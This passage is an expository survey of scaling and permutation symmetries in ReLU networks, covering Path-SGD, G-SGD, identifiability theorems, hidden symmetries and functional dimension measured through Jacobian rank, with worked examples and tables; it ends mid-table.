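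*Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) rescales each hidden neuron so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. In the running example, the first neuron's incoming weights (1, 2) have length √5 ≈ 2.24, so (1, 2, −1) → 2 becomes (0.45, 0.89, −0.45) → 4.47. The procedure starts at the first hidden layer and works upwards, because rescaling one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. In a network with batch normalization, the procedure multiplies γ and β by the same factor as the incoming weights. This fixes the filter's length but not the size of γ and β relative to the outgoing weights, so one free direction per scalable channel remains.

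One can also enforce the constraint throughout training. *Understanding symmetries in deep networks* (Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla, 2015) kept every filter at length 1 and reported better test results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than with batch normalization alone.

The second method balances each neuron by making its incoming and outgoing norms equal. If the squares of a neuron's incoming weights and bias add up to I and those of its outgoing weights to O, scaling by c changes the total to c²I + O/c². This is smallest at c⁴ = O/I, where both terms equal √(IO). Balancing the three neurons of the running example lowers the sum of all squared parameters from 45 to about 37.0. In deeper networks, balancing one neuron changes the norms of the neurons connected to it, so the calculation has to be repeated across the network. The sum of squares has a single minimum when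 all the weights are non-zero, because it is a convex function of the logarithms of the scaling factors.

Training sometimes does this by itself. An ℓ₂ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, favours the balanced member of each class. Deng and colleagues note that, without a penalty, training in very small steps keeps I − O constant, so an unbalanced neuron stays unbalanced.

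The third method multiplies weights along paths through the network, which avoids choosing a representative. A path runs from an input or a bias to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it, including the bias if it starts at one. Rescaling a hidden neuron on the path multiplies this product by c on the incoming side and 1/c on the outgoing side, so the value doesn't change. The output is the sum, over all paths whose neurons are all active, of the path's value times the input at its start (or times 1 if it starts at a bias).

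In the running example, the first neuron has the path values (2, 4, −2), the second (−3, 1, 1) and the third (−8, 4, 4). With the output bias, this makes ten numbers. They don't fully determine the function, because they don't specify when each neuron is active. The second neuron, (3, −1, −1) → −1, has the same path values as a neuron (−3, 1, 1) → 1, but at the input (2, 1) the second neuron contributes −4 and the other contributes 0. The ten numbers and the sign of each outgoing weight together determine the function.

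Deeper networks have far more paths than weights, so most path values are redundant. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18 at about 10⁵³. In a small example, a hidden neuron with two inputs and two outputs has four weights and four paths. The fourth path value equals the product of the second and third divided by the first, so only three are independent. This matches the number of weights minus one for the neuron's rescaling freedom.

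### Path-SGD and G-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss on a small batch of data changes with that weight. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) pointed out that SGD's steps depend on the scale of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes a·ReLU(wx) with w = a = 1, the input is 1, and the loss falls by 1 per unit increase in the output. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises both weights to 2 and the output from 1 to 4. The weights w = 10 and a = 0.1 compute the same function, but one step at the same learning rate changes them to w = 10.1 and a = 10.1, which raises the output to about 102.

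Multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c, but an update that respects the symmetry would have to grow by c. Path-SGD divides each weight's gradient by a correction γ(e), usually the sum, over all paths through that weight, of the squared product of the other weights on the path. Multiplying the weight by c divides γ(e) by c², so the update grows by c, as required. In the example, γ(e) is a² = 0.01 for w and w² = 100 for a. The step then gives w = 20 and a = 0.2, and the output is 4 as before.

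One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all the sums without listing the paths, which takes about as much computation as processing one extra training example per batch. The rule is derived from the norm of the vector of all path values, which rescaling cannot change. Neyshabur and colleagues relate this path norm to the smallest value that the largest incoming norm in the network can take under rescaling. Their update only approximates steepest descent for the path norm, since it treats each weight separately, but they proved that it gives equivalent networks equivalent updates.

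In the Path-SGD experiments, networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each were trained on four image datasets, starting from either balanced weights or the same weights strongly rescaled. SGD and AdaGrad, another common method, did far worse from the rescaled start, while Path-SGD gave identical curves from both. From balanced weights, Path-SGD often learned faster than the other two methods and sometimes reached a clearly lower test error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SGD without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) generalized slightly better than Path-SGD.

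Path-SGD still updates all S weights. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) introduced *G-SGD*, which trains only S − H numbers. They proved that if no weight is zero, one can choose S − H basis paths whose values determine the values of all the others. They select a skeleton of weights that gives every hidden neuron one incoming and one outgoing connection, and the basis consists of the paths with at most one weight outside the skeleton. At each step, G-SGD computes the ordinary gradient, converts it to a gradient for the basis paths, updates their values, and converts the result back to weights. During the conversion, G-SGD keeps H of the skeleton weights fixed, which fixes the scale of every neuron.

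A fixed weight also keeps its sign, which can prevent the network from computing some functions. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, G-SGD fixes all the outgoing weights. If they are all positive, the network can only compute convex functions, which never bend downwards. The function in the running example bends downwards because its second outgoing weight is −1. Meng and colleagues tried different combinations of signs on an image task and found no difference in performance. They suggest that their networks had enough spare neurons that the signs didn't matter.

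Their main test compared G-SGD with SGD on 34-layer networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Network and data | SGD | G-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts, CIFAR-10 | 7.76 | 7.00 |
| Without shortcuts, CIFAR-100 | 36.41 | 30.74 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 7.13 | 6.66 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 28.60 | 27.74 |

G-SGD's gains were larger in networks without shortcuts, where it handles the scaling symmetry of all the layers. In the residual networks, Meng and colleagues removed this symmetry only inside each block. An ordinary ℓ₂ penalty helped the residual networks more than G-SGD did, raising SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.87% to 94.29%. G-SGD with its own penalty, based on path values, reached 94.67%.

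In a second test, G-SGD's advantage shrank as networks with two hidden layers became wider. The share of redundant directions, H/S without biases, fell from 3.0% at width 8 to 0.18% at width 1,024. (The paper's table lists half these values.) Meng and colleagues concluded that the redundancy itself slows SGD, but width changes much else about training, and the test did not separate these effects. The gains also seem less likely to come from removing at most 3% of the coordinates than from changing the size and direction of the steps, which Path-SGD does without removing any coordinates.

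Later work supports that reading. Lebeurrier and colleagues' PathCond method rescales the network once before training, then runs ordinary SGD on all the weights. It chooses the scaling factors so that a step on the weights changes the path values roughly as a step taken directly on the path values would. On CIFAR-10, rescaling reduced the number of epochs (passes through the data) that fully connected networks needed to reach 99% training accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5. A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy with rescaling and 77% without it. Choosing the factors took no longer than about one epoch. In theory, rescaling should help most when layer widths vary a lot or the initial weights are small. It should help little when layers have equal width and standard initial weights, because their scales are already nearly right.

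### Where the quotient is not smooth

The logarithms used to count directions are undefined for zero weights. A few zeros cause no problem, but a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all zero, or whose outgoing weights are all zero, creates a singular point. Take a neuron with one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight a and no bias. When both weights are non-zero, its equivalence class is one branch of a hyperbola on which the product wa is constant. When wa = 0, there are five classes, all of which compute the zero function: the positive and negative halves of each axis, and the origin.

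Rescaling leaves the origin fixed, so the origin is a class by itself. This class has dimension zero instead of one, so rescaling removes no direction there. The half-axes cause a different problem. The settings (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) are equivalent, but the first is close to (1, 0) and the second is close to (0, 1), which belong to different classes. The same is true for any smaller positive number in place of 0.001, so these two classes have no disjoint neighbourhoods in the quotient. The quotient is therefore not a smooth manifold, because any two distinct points on a smooth manifold have disjoint neighbourhoods.

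Path values merge the five classes into a single point, wa = 0, but the resulting space isn't always smooth. If a neuron has several incoming and several outgoing weights, its path values form a multiplication table, and the set of all such tables has a sharp tip at zero, like a cone.

Dong and Cheng (2026) therefore exclude these neurons in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, which covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases. They also exclude pairs of neurons whose incoming weights are positive multiples of each other, since only the combined strength of such a pair affects the function. They show that the quotient is a smooth manifold on the parameter settings where every small change that preserves the function is a rescaling. Fixing each neuron's norm is continuous away from the zeros, so it avoids the jumps that sorting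 causes.

The excluded settings have zero volume, but training can approach them. An ℓ₂ penalty pushes the norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards equality. If the penalty drives an unneeded neuron towards zero, both norms therefore shrink together, and the neuron approaches the origin, which is the worst point.

### How large the saving is

Each scalable unit has its own incoming weights and bias. If the H scalable units have an average of k such parameters each, the network's total parameter count S is at least H·k, so H/S is at most 1/k. The output layer and the outputs of residual blocks add parameters but no free scaling factors, which lowers the ratio further.

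For one hidden layer with d₀ inputs, d₁ neurons and one output, S = (d₀ + 2)d₁ + 1 and H = d₁, so H/S is close to 1/(d₀ + 2), or a third with a single input. In a deep network with W neurons in every layer, each neuron has W incoming weights and a bias, so the ratio is about 1/(W + 1) regardless of depth. For a convolutional filter, the number of incoming weights is the number of positions in its window times the number of input channels.

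| Network | S | H | S − H | H/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 13 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 input, 128 hidden neurons | 385 | 128 | 257 | 33% |
| 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons | 100,609 | 128 | 100,481 | 0.13% |
| 4 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 32, 32 and 16 | 2,817 | 112 | 2,705 | 4.0% |
| 3 × 3 convolutions with 8, 12, 16 and 8 channels | 3,869 | 44 | 3,825 | 1.1% |
| Residual network with 36 scalable channels | 4,173 | 36 | 4,137 | 0.9% |
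| 1,000 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 | 10,011,001 | 10,000 | 10,001,001 | 0.1% |

All of these networks have one output, and the convolutional ones take a single-channel image as input. Doubling the width of a deep network roughly quadruples the number of weights but doubles the number of free scaling factors, so the fraction of parameters removed roughly halves.

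## Whether swapping and rescaling are the only symmetries

Removing the symmetries described so far leaves S − H coordinates. If ReLU networks had other symmetries, fewer coordinates might be enough. One question is which changes preserve the function at every weight setting, as a swap does. Another is which weight settings compute a given function. Answering the first doesn't answer the second, because a change may preserve the function at one setting but alter it at others.

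### Changes that work at every setting

Deng and colleagues studied universal changes in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU. A universal change is a rule T that turns every weight setting θ into a setting T(θ) with the same function. They proved that every quasianalytic T consists of the same reordering of the channels for every θ and a positive rescaling whose factors may depend on θ. For example, T could multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1 + b², where b is its bias, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The theorem assumes at least two channels in every hidden layer and a set of inputs that contains a small ball.

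A quasianalytic function is a smooth function whose derivatives of all orders at any single point determine it everywhere. Polynomials, exponentials and sines have this property. Two quasianalytic rules that agree on a small open region of weight space therefore agree on the whole space.

The theorem would fail for rules that are merely smooth. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron's incoming weight and bias are both close to −1. The neuron never becomes active, so small changes to its bias don't affect the output. A smooth rule can change the bias slightly when both numbers are within 0.1 of −1, with the change shrinking to zero at the edge of that range, and leave every other setting unchanged. This rule preserves the network's function at every setting, but it is neither a swap nor a rescaling. It isn't quasianalytic, because it leaves the parameters unchanged on a large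 region without doing so everywhere.

This result is the ReLU counterpart of Chen and colleagues' theorem about analytic changes in tanh networks. The nudge to the bias is a hidden symmetry, a change that preserves the function only at particular weight settings. The result shows that no quasianalytic rule can extend such a change to the whole weight space, but neither theorem shows how common those settings are.

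### How folds reveal the weights

We can find out which settings share a function by looking at the function's shape. A ReLU network with two inputs and one output has a graph made of flat pieces, like a sheet of folded paper. The folds lie where the sum inside a neuron's ReLU is zero, which is where the neuron switches on or off. For the first hidden layer, these places are straight lines, or hyperplanes if there are more than two inputs.

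In the running example, the folds lie along x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 and 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. The position of each line determines the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. The sharpness of a fold is the change in slope on crossing the line at a right angle. It equals the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector, which is 2√5 ≈ 4.5, −√10 ≈ −3.2 and 4√5 ≈ 8.9 for the three neurons. Rescaling doesn't change this product, so the fold determines everything about the neuron that rescaling preserves, except which side of the line the neuron is active on.

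Folds from later layers can bend, which is why mathematicians call them bent hyperplanes. For example, a network might have two first-layer neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 1). Where x₁ < 0, h₁ is zero, so the second-layer fold is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The fold bends at x₁ = 0 and slopes downwards to the right along 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. It bends again at x₂ = 0, where h₂ becomes zero, and runs straight down from there.

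The slope of −2 between the bends shows that the neuron's weight on h₁ is twice its weight on h₂. The bends also show the order of the layers, because where folds from two different layers cross, the earlier layer's fold normally continues straight and the later layer's fold bends.

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned these facts into an algorithm in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020). *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes the conditions it needs. The folds must be in general position, and each flat piece of the function must correspond to a single pattern of active neurons, so that no fold is invisible. For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the two folds must also cross somewhere, because the algorithm uses the bend where they cross to find the weight between the neurons.

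Grillo and Montúfar point out that the algorithm's guarantee covers only settings that meet these conditions, so it doesn't rule out another setting that violates them and computes the same function. The algorithm may also fail to determine on which side of its fold a neuron in the last hidden layer is active. For earlier layers, the bends in later folds show which side is active, but the last hidden layer has no later folds.

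### Networks with one hidden layer

The ambiguity about sides comes from the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by −1 but keep its outgoing weight. The fold keeps its position and sharpness, but the neuron is now active on the other side of it. By the identity, this flip changes the output by a linear function. Flipping several neurons can preserve the network's function if these linear functions cancel.

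Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

and

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) + 4, which is zero, so both networks compute the same function. At the input (3, 0), for example, both give −5. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, because that would require a factor of −1. The function therefore corresponds to two different points of the quotient.

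Ramakrishnan's example contradicts a lemma in the proof by Grigsby and colleagues, which states that the conditions on folds rule out hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar repaired the argument by adding a condition on products of weight matrices. In the first network above, multiplying the output weights by the matrix of incoming weights gives (1, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (0, 0). Almost every choice of weights gives a non-zero vector, and the new condition excludes the exceptions.

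Ramakrishnan also found every symmetry of networks with one hidden layer. Apart from swaps and rescalings, ReLU networks share three redundancies with tanh networks: a neuron without outgoing weights, a neuron without incoming weights, and two neurons that can merge. Two ReLU neurons can merge whenever one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. The only other possibility is a set of flips whose linear functions cancel.

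As with tanh, the proof subtracts one network from the other. The difference is zero everywhere, so it has no folds. If a ReLU term had a fold that no other term shared, it would be the only term without a derivative there, and the difference would have a fold too. Each remaining term must therefore share its fold with another, and such a pair can cancel the fold only through the identity above.

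Almost every parameter setting of a network with one hidden layer is identifiable, because the exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations and so have zero volume. Ramakrishnan gives a test with three conditions that one can check by hand. All outgoing weights must be non-zero, and no two neurons may have the same fold. If we multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight, no subset of the resulting vectors may add up to zero, whichever signs we give them.

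In the running example, these vectors are (2, 4), (−3, 1) and (−8, 4). No such combination gives zero, and the other requirements hold, so the network is identifiable. The six copies of a three-dimensional surface therefore make up all the settings of this architecture that compute the network's function.

### Which deep architectures have identifiable settings

For networks with more hidden layers, even the existence of identifiable settings needed a proof. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that such settings exist for networks whose layers never get wider after the input. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Neither result covers a network with 4 inputs and hidden layers of 8, 2 and 8 neurons. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem does, because it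 only requires the input and every hidden layer to have a width of at least two.

The theorems also differ in how strongly the function determines the weights. Phuong and Lampert compared a weight setting only with generic settings, which avoid a list of special coincidences. Almost all settings are generic, but one that isn't might still compute the same function.

| Result | Input and hidden widths | Settings among which the weights are unique |
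|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | At least 2, never increasing | Generic settings |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input, which has width at least 2 | Settings that meet the conditions on folds |
| Grillo and Montúfar | At least 2 | All settings |

The last column follows Grillo and Montúfar's reading of the earlier work. Their own proof has three steps, the first of which is to build a suitable network layer by layer. Within a chosen region, the folds of each layer run side by side, nearly parallel, and every fold of the next layer crosses all of them. They also keep at least one neuron in each layer active at every input in the original region, because a layer with no active neurons would pass on a constant and hide the folds made by earlier layers.

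They then show that any generic setting that computes the same function must produce the same pattern of folds, so it meets the same conditions and the reconstruction gives the same weights. Finally, they deal with special settings by counting dimensions. These settings satisfy polynomial equations, so their functions form a set of lower dimension than the set of all the network's functions. Such a set cannot contain every function near the constructed one, so there is an open region of functions that no special setting can compute.

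One of their examples shows why special settings need separate treatment. The two networks

−ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1)

and

−ReLU(ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) − 1)

compute the same function. It has three folds, which all start at the point (1, 0). The fold along x₂ = 0 comes from the first hidden layer in one network and from the second hidden layer in the other. The function therefore doesn't even determine which layer produced which fold.

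The method fails when a hidden layer has only one neuron. Everything after that neuron depends on one number, so the folds of later layers cannot cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable settings, though they call this part of their conjecture speculative.

Identifiable settings also help explain the theorem about universal changes. Near an identifiable setting, a rule that preserves the function can only swap and rescale. A continuous rule can't switch between orders of the neurons there, so it must use the same order throughout a small region. If the rule is quasianalytic, its behaviour in that region determines its behaviour everywhere else.

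These existence theorems give an open set of identifiable settings. Every setting in some small ball is therefore identifiable, and a random draw has a positive chance of landing in that ball. The theorems don't show that almost every setting is identifiable, which is true for networks with one hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open problem. In networks with polynomial activations, by contrast, if one generic setting is identifiable, then all generic settings are.

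In ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, the settings that aren't identifiable also have positive volume. If all the incoming weights and the bias of a second-layer neuron are negative, the neuron can never become active, because the outputs of the first layer are never negative. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of three neurons, and each weight and bias is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The three incoming weights and the bias of a given second-layer neuron are then all negative with probability 1/16, and the chance of this for at least one of the three neurons is about 18%. With ten neurons in each layer, the chance is only about 0.5%, but a setting can also fail to be identifiable in other ways.

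### Four sources of hidden symmetries

Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries, and they present the list as incomplete. One is the neuron that never becomes active. Suppose we feed the three hidden neurons of the running example into a second layer, where one neuron computes

ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃ − 1).

At the input (2, 1), the first layer gives h = (3, 4, 0), so the sum is −12 and the neuron outputs zero. The sum is at most −1 at every input, so it outputs zero everywhere. We could replace the four numbers with −1.1, −2, −0.7 and −0.9, or change the neuron's outgoing weight, without affecting the function. With a single outgoing weight, this neuron has five parameters that can all vary freely, and positive scaling accounts for only one of those five directions.

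A weight can also be irrelevant when both of the neurons it connects are useful. Take a network with one input x, first-layer neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron

g = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The neuron h₁ is active when x is positive, and g is active when x is below −1, so they are never active together. Changing the weight on h₁ from −1 to −3 therefore does not change g's output. At x = 2, the sum inside g changes from −3 to −7, but the ReLU turns both into zero. At x = −3, h₁ is zero and the sum is 2 with either weight. Only the weight between the two neurons can be changed in this way, because their other weights still affect the function.

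A later ReLU can also flatten the part of the function where earlier neurons have their folds. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and suppose the only neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3). This neuron is zero until x reaches 2, so the earlier folds at 0 and 1 disappear. The network computes ReLU(2x − 4), and we can't tell from that function where h₂ switches on. If we change the bias of h₂ from −1 to −0.8 and the later bias from −3 to −3.2, the function stays the same.

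The remaining mechanism occurs when a layer's outputs don't vary in enough directions. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1). For positive x, h₂ = h₁ + 1, so the points (h₁, h₂) lie on a line. A next-layer neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 5) is active only when x is greater than 2, where the points are on this line. The neurons ReLU(2h₁ − 4) and ReLU(2h₂ − 6) give the same output as this neuron at every x, as do all the mixtures in between. Moving between these neurons rotates the hyperplane around the point where it meets the line. Grigsby and colleagues proved a general version for layers whose outputs stay within a lower-dimensional plane wherever the next neuron is active, subject to conditions on the position of that plane.

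All four examples persist when the other weights change slightly, so they aren't isolated coincidences like the cancelling flips. Each also allows continuous changes, which lower the number of independent directions below S − H. In the experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, deeper random networks reached this maximum of S − H less often.

### Networks with no neuron to spare

Some of these redundancies suggest that the network is too large. A neuron that never becomes active can be left out, and so can one that duplicates another. A setting is minimal if no network with fewer neurons in some hidden layer, and no more in the others, computes the same function. Every identifiable setting is minimal, because if fewer neurons were enough, a spare neuron could have any incoming weights without affecting the function. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann's theorem implies that every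 minimal setting is also identifiable.

A minimal ReLU network isn't always identifiable. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks is a counterexample, and both are minimal because a function with three separate fold lines needs three neurons. Almost any small change to their weights removes the ambiguity. But Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of minimal settings that aren't identifiable, so sufficiently small changes to those settings don't remove the ambiguity. Such a set exists in every architecture with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer.

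Their construction gives two neurons in the last hidden layer positive incoming weights and biases. Since the previous layer's outputs are never negative, these two neurons are always active, and their ReLUs have no effect. For example, suppose two of the last-layer neurons compute

u = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and v = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1,

where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the previous layer. Let u contribute only to the network's first output and v only to its second, each with weight 1. We can replace u by

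u′ = u + 0.1v = 1.2h₁ + 2.1h₂ + 1.1,

which is also always positive, and let the first output use u′ − 0.1v. At h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, the original neurons give u = 12 and v = 11. The new neuron gives u′ = 13.1, and subtracting 1.1 gives 12 again.

Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix the two neurons in this way, as long as we apply its inverse to their outgoing weights. Such a matrix has four independent entries, two of which correspond to rescaling the neurons separately. That leaves two directions of hidden symmetry.

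Grillo and Montúfar compare dimensions to show that the networks can be minimal. Because of the two extra directions, the functions in this family have two fewer dimensions than the full set of functions the architecture can compute. Removing any neuron lowers the dimension of that full set by at least three, so the smaller networks together cannot compute every function in the family. For an open set of parameter settings, no smaller network computes the same function, so deleting neurons cannot remove this redundancy.

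The smallest architecture the theorem covers has two inputs, hidden layers of two and four neurons, and two outputs. It has S = 28 parameters and H = 6 scalable units, so the quotient has 22 dimensions. On part of weight space, however, the functions form only a 20-dimensional family. There, each function still corresponds to a two-dimensional set of points in the quotient after we remove every swap and rescaling.

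This mixing can't be added to the list of symmetries that define the quotient, because it preserves the network's function only while both neurons stay active. If the bias of u were −5 instead of 1, u would be inactive at h₁ = h₂ = 0 and contribute 0 to the first output. After the mixing, u′ would also be inactive, but the correction −0.1v would add −0.1 to that output. A quotient with exactly one point for each function would therefore need different rules for merging settings in different parts of weight space.

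## Measuring how many independent directions the weights have

Hidden symmetries take too many forms to list, but we can measure their combined effect without identifying them. We find how the outputs respond to a small change in each weight, then count how many of these responses are independent. The count is S − H unless continuous hidden symmetries lower it.

### The Jacobian and its rank

For a given weight setting and a finite set of inputs, the Jacobian is a table with one column per parameter and one row for each output at each input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. In the running example, the third neuron is inactive at the input (2, 1), so the row for this input is

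(4, 2, 2, 3, −2, −1, −1, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

Each neuron has four entries, two for its incoming weights, one for its bias and one for its outgoing weight. The last entry is for the output bias.

The rank of the table is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. It equals the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change these outputs. For a fixed set of inputs, this rank is called the batch functional dimension, and the functional dimension is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs gives. Inputs exactly on a fold don't count, because ReLU has no derivative there. Grillo and Montúfar also maximize over the weight settings, which makes the functional dimension a property of the architecture. Their theorem implies that this maximum is S − H when the input and all hidden layers have width at least two.

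The running example has a functional dimension of ten. Where a neuron is active, its first three columns are multiples of x₁, x₂ and 1, and its fourth column is the sum inside the ReLU, which is a linear combination of the other three. Each neuron therefore contributes at most three independent columns, and the output bias adds one more.

These ten columns are independent. Suppose a weighted sum of them is zero at every input. Only the first neuron's columns can jump or change slope at that neuron's fold, so its part of the sum must have zero value and zero slope there. Because that part is linear, it must then be zero everywhere. The same holds for the other two neurons, which leaves only the constant from the output bias, and that must be zero too.

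### Why the rank cannot exceed S − H

The upper bound follows from the direction in which each rescaling initially moves the weights, such as (1, 2, −1) → −2 for the first neuron of the running example. Moving the weights in this direction changes no output to first order, so the Jacobian times this vector is zero for any inputs.

A network has H such vectors, one for each scalable unit, and they are independent if no bias is zero. A table's rank plus the number of independent vectors it turns into zero equals its number of columns, so the rank here is at most S − H.

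The rank is also at most S − H at settings with zero biases. A small enough change to the weights cannot lower the rank, so if such a setting had a rank above S − H, a nearby setting without zero biases would too, which contradicts the bound for those settings.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) prove in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the rank is also the same throughout an equivalence class. Rescaling multiplies each column of the Jacobian by a positive number, and reordering neurons permutes the columns. Neither changes the rank, so the rank is well defined on the quotient, unlike the curvature of the loss.

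When the rank is lower than S − H, it is because the outputs depend only on the paths whose neurons are all active. If no weight is zero, the path values themselves have S − H independent directions. The basis paths of G-SGD illustrate this, and *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) proves that no feedforward ReLU network with nonzero weights has fewer.

### How activation patterns set the rank

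Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden neuron, which computes b·ReLU(ax + c) + d. It has four parameters and one scaling factor, so its rank is at most three. The table shows the rank on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 for typical weights.

| Inputs where the neuron is active | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | d, d, d | 1 |
| 0 | bc + d, d, d | 2 |
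| 2 | d, d, b(2a + c) + d | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | bc + d, b(a + c) + d, d | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | d, b(a + c) + d, b(2a + c) + d | 3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | bc + d, b(a + c) + d, b(2a + c) + d | 2 |

In the last row, the three outputs are always equally spaced, so any two of them determine the third.

The activation pattern records which neurons are active at which inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, except on a set of zero volume, this pattern determines the rank on any fixed set of inputs. Around almost every weight setting, the other settings that give the same outputs on those inputs form a smooth surface of dimension S minus the rank. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) shows that the functional dimension itself equals the rank of a map constructed from activation patterns.

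Adding inputs with the same pattern soon stops raising the rank, because within one pattern every entry of the Jacobian is a linear function of the input plus a constant. In the running example, a thousand inputs close to (2, 1) give a rank of at most three. The three folds divide the plane into seven regions, and reaching a rank of ten requires inputs from at least four of them.

Neurons that are always active together further reduce the number of independent directions. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) bounds this number for networks with one hidden layer and no biases when the inputs come from only two regions. If m neurons are active in exactly the same regions, they can mix like the pair of always-active neurons described earlier, which removes m² directions from the count instead of m.

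One of the paper's examples has three inputs, four hidden neurons and three outputs, which makes 24 parameters. Scaling gives four directions in which the weights can change without changing the network's output. If two neurons share an activation pattern and the other two each have their own, the total number of such directions rises to 2² + 1 + 1 = 6, so at most 18 directions remain.

### Computing the rank

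In practice, one computes the rank as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs, usually at random.
2. Run the network on one input and store the sum inside every neuron.
3. Pick one output and run backpropagation from it, the procedure that normally computes the gradient of the loss. This gives the derivatives of that output with respect to all S parameters, which form one row of the Jacobian.
4. Repeat for every output and every input, and stack the rows.
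5. Compute the singular values of the resulting table and count those above a threshold.
6. To estimate the functional dimension, add inputs until the count stops rising.

The singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond when the weights change along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In exact arithmetic, the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. But computers round numbers, so singular values that should be zero come out slightly positive. For example, the table with rows (1, 1/3) and (3, 1) has rank one, because the second row is three times the first. If we round 1/3 to 0.3333, the second row is no longer an exact multiple of the first, and the second singular value becomes about 0.00003 instead of zero.

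*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) uses an approximate rank, the number of singular values that are at least ε. The paper applies it to derivatives with respect to the inputs, but it works equally well for derivatives with respect to the weights. The count includes rounding errors if ε is too small, and if ε is too large it omits weak but real directions, such as those of a neuron that is active at only a few inputs. The count is most reliable when a wide gap separates the large singular values from the tiny ones.

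The threshold also breaks the invariance under rescaling. Multiplying the columns by different nonzero factors preserves the exact rank but changes the singular values, so some of them may cross ε.

If the inputs are chosen ideally, the number needed to reach the functional dimension is at most that dimension. If they are random, more are usually needed, because some regions are small and rarely sampled. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues bound the risk of missing directions in terms of p, the probability that a random input lands in the least likely region. In the running example with standard normal inputs, p is about 0.5%, and their bound limits the chance of missing a direction to 20% with about 4,000 inputs and to 2% with 40,000. The bound is cautious because inputs from every region aren't necessary. It also assumes that the distribution can produce any input, which isn't true of a distribution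 of photographs.

### Networks calibrated to reach the maximum

Deng and colleagues tested whether networks reach S − H. They used three fully connected, three convolutional and three residual architectures, all with one output. The fully connected networks had four inputs, and the others took 8 × 8 images. For each architecture and activation, they drew random weights five times and calibrated the hidden layers on 2S random inputs so that the inputs fell on both sides of the activations' bends. They then kept the weights fixed and computed the rank on 8S inputs (22,536 for the largest fully connected network).

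All 45 ReLU networks and all 45 leaky ReLU networks had a rank of exactly S − H. The table compares the largest architecture of each type with the same architecture using HardTanh, which has bends at −1 and 1. The ranks are averages over the five draws.

| Network | S | S − H | ReLU | HardTanh, both bends | HardTanh, one bend, zero padding | HardTanh, one bend, adjusted padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
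| Fully connected | 2,817 | 2,705 | 2,705 | 2,817 | 2,705 (no padding) | – |
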